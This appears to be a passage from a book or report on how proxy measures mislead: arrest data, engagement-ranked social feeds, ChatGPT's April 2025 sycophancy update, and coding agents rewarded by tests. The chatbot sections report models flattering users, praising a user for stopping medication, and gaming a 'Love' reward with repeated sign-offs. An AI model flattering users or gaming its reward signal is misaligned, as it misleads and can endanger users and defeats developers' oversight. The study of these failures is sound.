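Surveys of crime victims include offences that nobody reported to the police. In the past, victims' descriptions of violent offenders have shown roughly the same racial mix as arrest data, which is one reason researchers trust arrest data more for violent crime than for other crimes. But victims often can't name the offender, so survey answers can't be linked to an individual defendant's score. The surveys could help supply an overall rate of offending as an anchor, though a rate for the general population may not hold for defendants. They also miss murder and crimes without a direct victim, such as drug dealing.

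Self-reports can cover drug crime and, with consent, be linked to a person's risk score. Defendants have reasons to hide offences, especially before trial, so a self-report study would need strong legal guarantees of confidentiality. If one group trusted those guarantees less than another, the answers would also be biased.

Police incident files include crimes that did not lead to an arrest, so Fogliato and colleagues could use them to calculate arrest rates. But the files leave out unreported crimes, and the national files do not identify offenders, so nobody can follow an individual through them. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that these data alone cannot correct the bias.

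Restricting the target to murder and rape would reduce the racial difference in arrest rates, but it would leave few cases to learn from. Only 9,181 of the incidents in the 16 states were murders, and many rapes do not lead to an arrest. A model trained on those arrests could severely understate the risk from sex offenders, and it would be of little use for predicting the burglaries and assaults that a judge may worry about.

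For some offences, researchers have measured conduct without relying on the police. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite one study that estimated speeding from mobile phone movements and found that ticket rates varied between neighbourhoods even after accounting for how much people sped. Another combined surveys with street observation to estimate who was delivering drugs in Seattle, and found that the concentration of police led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered them. Such studies can provide the differences in arrest rates between places that a correction needs, but only for the offence they measure. For most other crimes, an analyst can still repeat the analysis under a range of assumptions about undetected crime and report where the conclusion changes, as both Fogliato's and Zanger-Tishler's teams did.

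## Social media feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies record clicks, replies and shares, and their software ranks posts largely by how many of these each post is predicted to attract. Arrest records give courts a partial record of crime, but the companies have no comparable record of whether a post left its reader better informed or glad to have seen it. Outsiders who wanted to know whether this ranking served users had to collect that data themselves, mostly by asking people about the posts in their own feeds.

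### How weights decide what people see

When someone opens a feed, the software estimates how likely that person is to take each of several actions on each available post. It multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and puts the posts with the highest totals first:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the chance of a like, and w₁ the number of points a like is worth. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter, now X, predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

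The example below uses invented probabilities for one user and two posts.

| | Holiday photo | Political insult |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of a comment | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a reshare | 0% | 1% |
| Score if a like earns 1 point and a comment or reshare earns 5 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Score if a like earns 1 point and a comment or reshare earns 30 | 0.70 | 1.60 |

The user's expected behaviour is the same in both scoring rows, but the insult ranks above the photo once a comment or reshare is worth more than 7.5 likes. The formula also gives an angry comment as many points as a kind one. Engineers can check the probabilities against what users do, just as a hospital can check a cost forecast against its bills. That check can't show whether the weights are right, because the weights express how much the company values each action.

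### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the News Feed would do more to help people interact with friends and family. According to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on leaked company documents, the stated aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being. Zuckerberg cited research suggesting that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to each other, and said he expected time spent on Facebook to fall. Facebook also had a commercial motive, according to the documents, because comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017 and staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site.

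The company measured success with a points system for "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, a reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points depending on whether the people were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

The change worked by commercial measures. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had said it would, but the decline in comments slowed, and tests in August 2018 mostly showed more people using Facebook each day. That summer, company data scientists repeatedly surveyed users and found that many thought their feeds had got worse.

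Researchers suggested a reason in other internal work, writing that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", which the new system rewarded heavily. The system also boosted posts from close connections, which users found more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances, but Hagey and Horwitz report that the harm from rewarding comments and reshares outweighed this gain.

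Publishers and politicians also adapted to the formula, which made the problem worse. In an internal report from April 2019, Facebook researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from 50% to 80% negative because of the change. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were spreading while news videos and articles about self-care and animals did poorly. His example was a post about white people that drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

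These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of 2018, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own attacks. Insults and threats on public pages about Spanish politics rose 43% in the 15 months after the 2017 clashes over Catalan independence, but the conflict itself could explain much of that increase. The user surveys are better evidence because they did not depend on anyone's business or campaign.

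Facebook's staff proposed fixes, and in spring 2020 the company reduced the boost for posts likely to be reshared in long chains, but only for civic and health information and in a few countries. According to a memo by Anna Stepanov, who led the team, Zuckerberg was open to testing a wider change but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging the change partly by MSI, the measure that needed fixing. In August 2021 it announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

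The Journal published its report the following month. Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimisation to some extent, and that the company had a team to limit the damage. Stone's point is reasonable, but the memos claimed only that the change had made the feed angrier and rewarded sensational posts. Outsiders could now read that conclusion but not rerun the surveys and tests behind it.

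### Asking Twitter users about their own feeds

Milli and colleagues found a way to do similar research without a leak or the company's cooperation. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online survey platform. The procedure was:

1. Each participant installed a browser extension, which copied the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking had chosen for them.
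2. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed.
3. The participant saw both sets mixed together in random order and answered questions about each tweet, including what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Participants could repeat the process in later rounds, and they completed it 1,730 times in total. The chronological feed reflects only people's choice of accounts, so differences between the two sets come from the ranking. The table gives these differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers normally vary.

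| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Hostility to political opponents in political tweets | +0.24 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's version of the paper, 62% of political tweets in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed. Hostility to opponents appeared in 46% of political tweets in the ranked feed and 38% in the chronological feed.

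Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. The audit found that users only slightly preferred the ranked feed's tweets overall and liked its political tweets less, as one would expect if the objective tracked attention better than what people value. The mismatch was clearest in politics. Tweets from the other political side made up a larger share of political tweets in the ranked feed (16%) than in the chronological one (11%), so the ranking did not confine people to their own side.

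Readers might misjudge an author's anger, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets and got similar results. Other weaknesses are harder to fix. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national survey, and they answered questions about every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The researchers also didn't have the engagement scores, so they couldn't run the usual calibration test, which compares posts with equal scores. They could compare only the posts at the top of each feed.

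The team published its data, which *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reused to study which political accounts gained visibility. A later audit, described in Stanford University's *How 'For You' feeds amplify outrage* (2026), measured users' values differently, by giving 715 X users a questionnaire covering 19 basic values. The researchers compared each person's answers with the values expressed in posts from their ranked feed and their feed of followed accounts. Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the ranked feed than posts that matched them. The effect also appeared to vary by party. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Democrats got more provocative posts, for reasons that remain unclear.

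### The 2020 election experiments with Meta

A feed can show people posts they dislike without changing their politics. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, tested for such a change by moving some consenting users from the ranked feed to a chronological one (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Over three months, the switch did not significantly change their political knowledge, their attitudes or their affective polarisation, meaning how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

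The same collaboration ran an experiment that removed reshares, the type of post that had worried Facebook's researchers. The experiment covered a random subset of 23,000 Facebook users (Princeton University, 2023) and also had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

A result that is not statistically significant may still be consistent with an effect that matters. Cunningham (2023) calculated that showing posts chronologically, removing reshares and showing fewer posts from like-minded sources each affected polarisation by less than 0.03 SD, with a margin of error of about 0.03 either way. US polarisation rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years, or roughly 0.03 a year, so the experiments could have missed an effect equal to a typical year's rise. The researchers also surveyed people after an average of only six weeks, and changed individual users' feeds but not their friends'. Cunningham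 guesses that the total effect of social media could be 10 or 20 times what such experiments detect. He still doubts that social media is the main cause of US polarisation, which began rising long before social media existed and, between 1996 and 2012, rose fastest among groups that used the internet least.

Critics also objected to the timing. Around the start of November 2020, in the middle of the study, Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. The experiment therefore compared the chronological feed with a temporarily cleaned-up ranked feed. This casts most doubt on the finding that the chronological feed showed people more untrustworthy content, because the usual ranking might also have shown more of it than the temporary one did. It also makes the null result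 for attitudes weaker evidence of how the ranking works in normal times.

The journal Science published an editorial about these concerns. Its editor in chief, Holden Thorp, said that the problem did not warrant a correction but that readers should know about it, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers about its actions.

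Meta could reject a study design only on legal, privacy or practical grounds, according to University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over what they wrote. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the work rigorous and trustworthy. But in Tech Policy Press' *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, he described the arrangement as "independence by permission" and said it was not a model for future collaborations. A company that controls both the data and the system can choose which outsiders study the system, and can change it during the study.

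*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for the null result. X lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, so the researchers could assign people to either without the company's help. They paid 4,965 US users to keep the assigned setting for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed used X more, and their views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 SD. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

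The asymmetry probably arose because the ranked feed led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. If something similar happens on Facebook, turning off its ranking would not undo the ranking's earlier effects. This explanation is uncertain because only 24% of participants had been using the chronological feed, and people who choose it may respond differently to new content. The experiment shows that ranking can influence opinion, but not that it gives users something they don't want.

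### Reranking feeds without the platform

Outsiders can now replace a platform's ranking with their own instead of turning ranking off. A browser extension intercepts a volunteer's feed, sends the posts to a server for scoring and displays them in a new order. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used this method on X in the summer of 2024 for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), and published the results in Science the following year. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or undemocratic attitudes, and the extension moved them down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others.

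After a week, participants who saw fewer such posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the opposing party, on a scale from 0 to 100, than a comparison group. Those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Anger reported within the feed also changed as expected, by about five points, but the change didn't last. The study was completed by 1,256 people. About three-quarters said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

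The experiment shows that a feed's content can change users' feelings, but it doesn't show that engagement ranking causes all of the hostile content. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. It is also unclear whether reducing hostile content lowers use of the platform. The 2024 paper found no significant change in use, while ScienceBlog reports that people who saw less hostile content spent somewhat less time on X.

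Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer test. They assigned 9,386 people to the normal ranking or to one of five alternatives on Facebook, X and Reddit, for up to six months around the 2024 US election. Some alternatives promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, or posts likely to appeal to both parties. Another added news from reliable sources. Compared with the normal ranking, the five together had these effects:

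- Affective polarisation fell by 0.027 SD, including a 1.5-degree smaller gap between feelings towards the two parties.
- Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X.
- Users' ratings of their experience fell by 0.038 SD.

The team found no significant effect on well-being, news knowledge or support for partisan violence. The fall in polarisation is statistically significant but about the size of an effect that the Meta experiments could have missed, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, and people mostly use social media on phones, so a change by the platforms themselves might have a larger effect. Such a change would also give publishers a reason to write differently, which an experiment on scattered volunteers cannot test.

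The social network Bluesky lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 US users around the same election. Compared with a chronological feed, a feed designed to maximise engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Users' own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. A third feed limited the influence of extreme and very frequent posters, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did. The researchers wrote all three ranking rules, so they knew exactly what they were comparing, but their engagement feed only imitated those of the large platforms.

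This kind of outcome data is expensive. The hospitals that checked their risk scores already had the medical records, whereas the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2024) put the cost of recruiting and paying enough participants to test one ranking at about $50,000. But browser tools let researchers study a platform even when they have no legal right to its data.

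### Whether surveys are a better measure than behaviour

Survey answers are also proxies. People may say they want civil discussion because it sounds respectable, then seek out arguments. Participants may also tire of answering the same questions about twenty tweets, which Milli and colleagues could not fully rule out even after excluding people who failed attention checks. A post can also be unpleasant but worth reading, as news of a war often is. A defender of engagement ranking can argue that how people spend their time is better evidence of what they want than their survey answers.

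The problem with this argument is that people reply both to posts they love and to posts that enrage them, and a count of replies doesn't distinguish the two. Survey answers can, so they add information that engagement data lack, even if they shouldn't always overrule behaviour. Milli and colleagues suggest using surveys to learn which kinds of engagement indicate that a user valued a post. Platforms would still use engagement data, which they can collect constantly, whereas surveys are sparse and costly.

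The researchers' data show the risk of relying on stated preferences alone. They reranked each participant's roughly twenty tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The resulting top ten were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but partisanship fell mostly because there were fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the drop in tweets from the other side. A larger pool of tweets might also have contained more civil ones from the other side.

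Some newer tools let users set the priorities themselves. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose how much weight their feeds gave to different values, and the resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked ones. Ziv Epstein, first author of the study of 715 X users, warns that his team's similar tool could merely echo people's tastes.

Users' satisfaction can also conflict with benefits to society. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, adding reliable news reduced polarisation more than any other change, by 0.044 SD, but it also lowered users' ratings of their experience by 0.068 SD. Whether that feed is an improvement depends on the intended outcome, which cannot be settled by a survey. In 2018, Facebook publicly chose well-being and closer relationships as its goals. By that standard, its users' complaints about their feeds were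 more relevant than the number of comments they wrote. If a company wanted only more activity, the same points system would have been a reasonable objective.

Survey answers are most useful as a check when the ranking software is not optimized to raise them. If a platform adds them to the score, the software may learn to show posts that earn good ratings without serving users any better, a risk that also arises when developers train chatbots on user ratings. The platform would then need another measure, outside the score, to find out whether users were better off.

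## A ChatGPT update trained partly on user ratings

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT trained partly on users' ratings of its answers. The company withdrew the update within days because the chatbot had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people or agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's first post about the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its fuller second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), added that the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

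The update changed GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April, and users complained right away. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". When another user wrote that they were going to stop taking their medication, the reply began "I am so proud of you", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to make ChatGPT less creepy* (2025). Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the chatbot's standing instructions to limit the problem. The next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

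### How a new reward can change which answer wins

When OpenAI trains a model by reinforcement learning, it combines several reward signals into one score. These signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models' behavior. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer. These ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes made at the same time weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

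A new signal can have this effect even if the old one keeps its full weight. In the hypothetical example below, someone asks about a plan to quit a job and open a café. Each answer's total is its primary reward plus *w* times its predicted user rating.

| Hypothetical example | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary reward | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Predicted user rating | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total if *w* = 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
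| Total if *w* = 0.25 | 0.925 | 0.825 |
| Total if *w* = 1 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall once *w* exceeds 0.5, although the primary reward still favours the frank answer by the same margin. Small changes can also add up. If two new signals each favoured flattery by 0.4 with a weight of 0.3, either alone would leave the frank answer ahead, but together they would put the flattering answer first. OpenAI described a similar effect, saying that each change had looked beneficial individually.

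Neither post gives the real weights, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that employees who examined the update also concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Nobody has reported retraining the model without the ratings signal, which would show how much of the flattery the signal caused.

Meta did publish an experiment of this kind on its own chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would give an answer a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. They then trained three chatbots that differed only in the weight given to this reward, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, a weight of 0.1 raised Love reactions by 9.7%,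 and a weight of 0.3 raised them by 28%.

The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell in both versions, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. When the researchers optimized the Love reward too aggressively, the model repeated closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" to attract hearts. The reward model also sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom give hearts to refusals.

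The Love reward nevertheless predicted Love reactions accurately. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions from real users. The researchers had chosen these reactions partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. This link to continued use is not evidence that the answers helped users.

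### Why the favourable results prevailed

OpenAI had several kinds of evidence before the release:

- **Offline tests** of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** mostly concerned harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions such as those about suicide.
- **A live comparison** showed that the small number of users who received the update liked it. They preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily, four employees told the Times.
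- **Expert testers** tried the model by hand, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that the model was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. But OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers, and it followed the metrics. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary on OpenAI's second post, considered this decision the company's biggest mistake.

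The live comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and usage. A model trained to earn a thumbs-up should do well on the ratings, and probably on the other two measures, whether or not its advice is good. The offline tests did not depend on users' approval, but they did not measure flattery. Of the evidence OpenAI had, only the testers' impressions were both independent of the new reward and relevant to the fault.

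### What OpenAI promised and what it has reported since

In its second post, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- add sycophancy tests to the release process, and improve its offline tests and live comparisons;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow the Model Spec;
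- let volunteers try some updates early;
- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first post had also promised to change how the company used feedback, so that long-term satisfaction would count heavily.

OpenAI has since published sycophancy figures for GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. PCWPlus.hu's *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian news report from October 2026, summarises them. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic answers fell from 14.5% for GPT-4o to less than 6%. In early measurements of real use, it fell by 69% among free users and 75% among subscribers. TechRound's *ChatGPT has been flattering you and it could be costing your business* reports that release notes for a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 described an effort to reduce "teaser-style phrasing", such as hints that something surprising would follow.

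OpenAI has begun to measure sycophancy and announce some changes in tone. But the figures come from OpenAI itself, and they do not show whether a poor result has ever stopped a release or how much user ratings now count in training.

### What outsiders could see

Users could find this fault without outcome data by reading the answers. Praise for a soggy cereal café, for example, is obviously unearned. Outside developers could also test the model directly. By the time of the rollback, Tim Duffy had published a sycophancy test called syco-bench, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong*.

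The effect of the answers on people's decisions, beliefs or health was much harder to measure. Researchers would need to know who received the flattering version, what those people did afterwards, and how similar people fared without it. OpenAI's live comparison had set up two such groups, but the company compared their ratings and usage. It was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had received puzzling emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them.

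Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases show that the possible harm is serious, but not how common it is or how many of the crises would have happened anyway. An earlier study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be partly because people who are already struggling use chatbots more.

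Outsiders can seldom get chat records in bulk, and these records answer only part of the question. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that 37.5% of the chatbots' messages in its participants' logs ascribed grand significance to the user. The participants were an unusual group, so the figure doesn't describe typical conversations. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) acknowledges a more basic limit, which is that transcripts can't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead.

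### Experiments on the effects of flattering answers

Researchers have since run experiments that assign people to more or less flattering chatbots. The best known appears in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). In its live study, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed their actions or disapproved of them. The affirming chatbot endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did.

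People who talked to the affirming chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in two further experiments, which used imagined conflicts and had 1,605 participants in total. Neither making the reply's style warm or machine-like nor telling people that a human wrote it made a significant difference to these judgements. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirming ones.

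The study compared affirmation with disapproval and had no neutral chatbot, so some of the difference may come from disapproval making people more apologetic. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In one of its experiments, with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with the neutral chatbot did.

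Their main experiment lasted three weeks and looked at relationships more broadly. The researchers assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day. Compared with the neutral group, the sycophantic group:

- came closer to wanting advice from the chatbot as much as from friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale;
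- reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 against 5.70;
- spent about as much time with other people.

The effects are small and don't show that anyone lost a friend, and the researchers had preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory. But the effects appeared after only about ten conversations, and people may confide in a chatbot for years.

The most reassuring evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), in which 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, including investments, forecasts, and how much money to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot. The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Even so, the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions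 shrank by 0.22 SD compared with people who had no chatbot, whereas it should have grown if the advice had simply entrenched their views. On questions with a correct answer, accuracy rose by 0.12 SD. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen.

A more sycophantic version of the chatbot narrowed the gap less, but did not significantly widen it compared with having no chatbot. This is probably because people got useful information from the chatbot and allowed for some bias in its tone. The result is compatible with the one in Science because the two studies used different comparisons, and a sycophantic chatbot can be worse than a frank one but still better than none. Dividing money in an experiment is also very different from deciding whether to stop taking medication, and no ethical experiment could assign people at risk of delusions to a chatbot that encourages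 such beliefs.

### Why ratings are a poor guide to these effects

In the live study by Cheng and colleagues, people rated the affirming chatbot's answers as better, trusted it more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three of their chatbots without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. People who chose it tended to say it understood them best, while those who chose the challenging one tended to praise its objective advice.

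*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared accuracy and user approval across four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had instructions to put accuracy before agreement, two had instructions to be sycophantic, and the standard version had no special instructions. In an automated test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended with the right answer on 81.9% of questions, the standard version on 59.6%, and the most sycophantic on 8.7%. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these chatbots, they rated their satisfaction with the accuracy-first version 3.76 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.41 for the standard version. In a separate study, 198 people revised emails using the chatbots' feedback, and the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly.

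The accuracy and satisfaction figures come from different tasks, so the study does not show that people knowingly preferred wrong answers. The accuracy-first version may also have seemed colder. Still, a developer who chose among these versions by satisfaction would have rejected the most accurate one.

Users may not recognise flattery unless someone asks about it. When a questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) raised the subject, people rated highly sycophantic chatbots as much more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a difference of 2.32 SD. But in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), most novices working on a technical problem could not tell a sycophantic chatbot from a less sycophantic one. They rated both as highly helpful and reliable, although the sycophantic one misled them.

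### How much current models flatter

Newer measurements of sycophancy vary widely because they count different things. Anthropic used an automated classifier on about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked its chatbot, Claude, for personal guidance. The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they did not. Anthropic then trained its next models on invented relationship problems. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as its predecessor on relationship questions. The test continued real conversations in which older models had given in. Anthropic notes that many other things changed between the two models, so it cannot attribute the drop to the new training alone.

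Naveed and Fain found that the standard GPT-5.4-mini agreed with a user's stated opinion 72% to 80% of the time on questions with two possible answers. A neutral model would agree about half the time. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies. On average, the models were about as sycophantic as the chatbot in their experiment, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

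### Whether ordinary feedback is enough

OpenAI reversed the update within days because users complained, which suggests that ordinary feedback can correct this kind of error. An experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann supports this view. People found their chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less when it was more sycophantic than usual, so a company that goes too far can expect its users to object.

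However, the rollback left users with a model that was still too sycophantic. OpenAI restored its late-March version, which it wanted to keep for its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman had said that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version was one of them. Complaints had led OpenAI to withdraw the most blatantly sycophantic version, but a milder one stayed in use for more than three months because GPT-4o remained the default until August.

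Ratings can also miss harm that has already happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) found that users gave more favourable thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings than average to conversations with Claude that could distort their beliefs, values or actions. Ratings were well below average when a person's values or actions appeared to have been distorted, so some users evidently noticed a problem. But ratings stayed above average when the person had come to hold distorted beliefs, and someone who believes a false answer has no reason to give it a thumbs-down.

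After OpenAI released GPT-5, some users complained that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. In response, the company later let users choose a "friendly" personality. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. His message linked to a list of goals, including raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

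## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

User ratings misled OpenAI because people can like a bad answer. Coding agents are AI agents that read, edit and run software, and their developers can reward them for code that works, which seems more objective. Developers usually measure this with automated tests, short programs that run part of the software and check the results. Flattery doesn't affect a test, but a test checks only what the person who wrote it thought to check, and audits in 2026 found errors in many of the tests that developers use for training.

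### How a repaired bug becomes a reward

Training requires thousands of tasks, which AI developers take from public code repositories. A repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. On the hosting site GitHub, someone reports a problem as an *issue*, and a programmer proposes a change in a *pull request*. The people in charge of the project, its maintainers, decide whether to *merge* the change into the main code.

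The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, describe how a merged pull request becomes a training task:

1. Software separates the repair from the tests that came with it.
2. It restores the project to its state before the repair.
3. It confirms that the tests fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.
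4. The agent receives the issue and the old code, but not the tests, and submits a change.
5. The reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fail.

The agent attempts each task several times, often eight. In a common training method, attempt *i* receives the advantage

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward of the group. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat attempts with a positive advantage and less likely to repeat the others. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each pass gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the task.

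The check in step 3 shows that an agent can earn the reward, but not that every correct repair would earn it or that only correct repairs would.

### False passes and false failures

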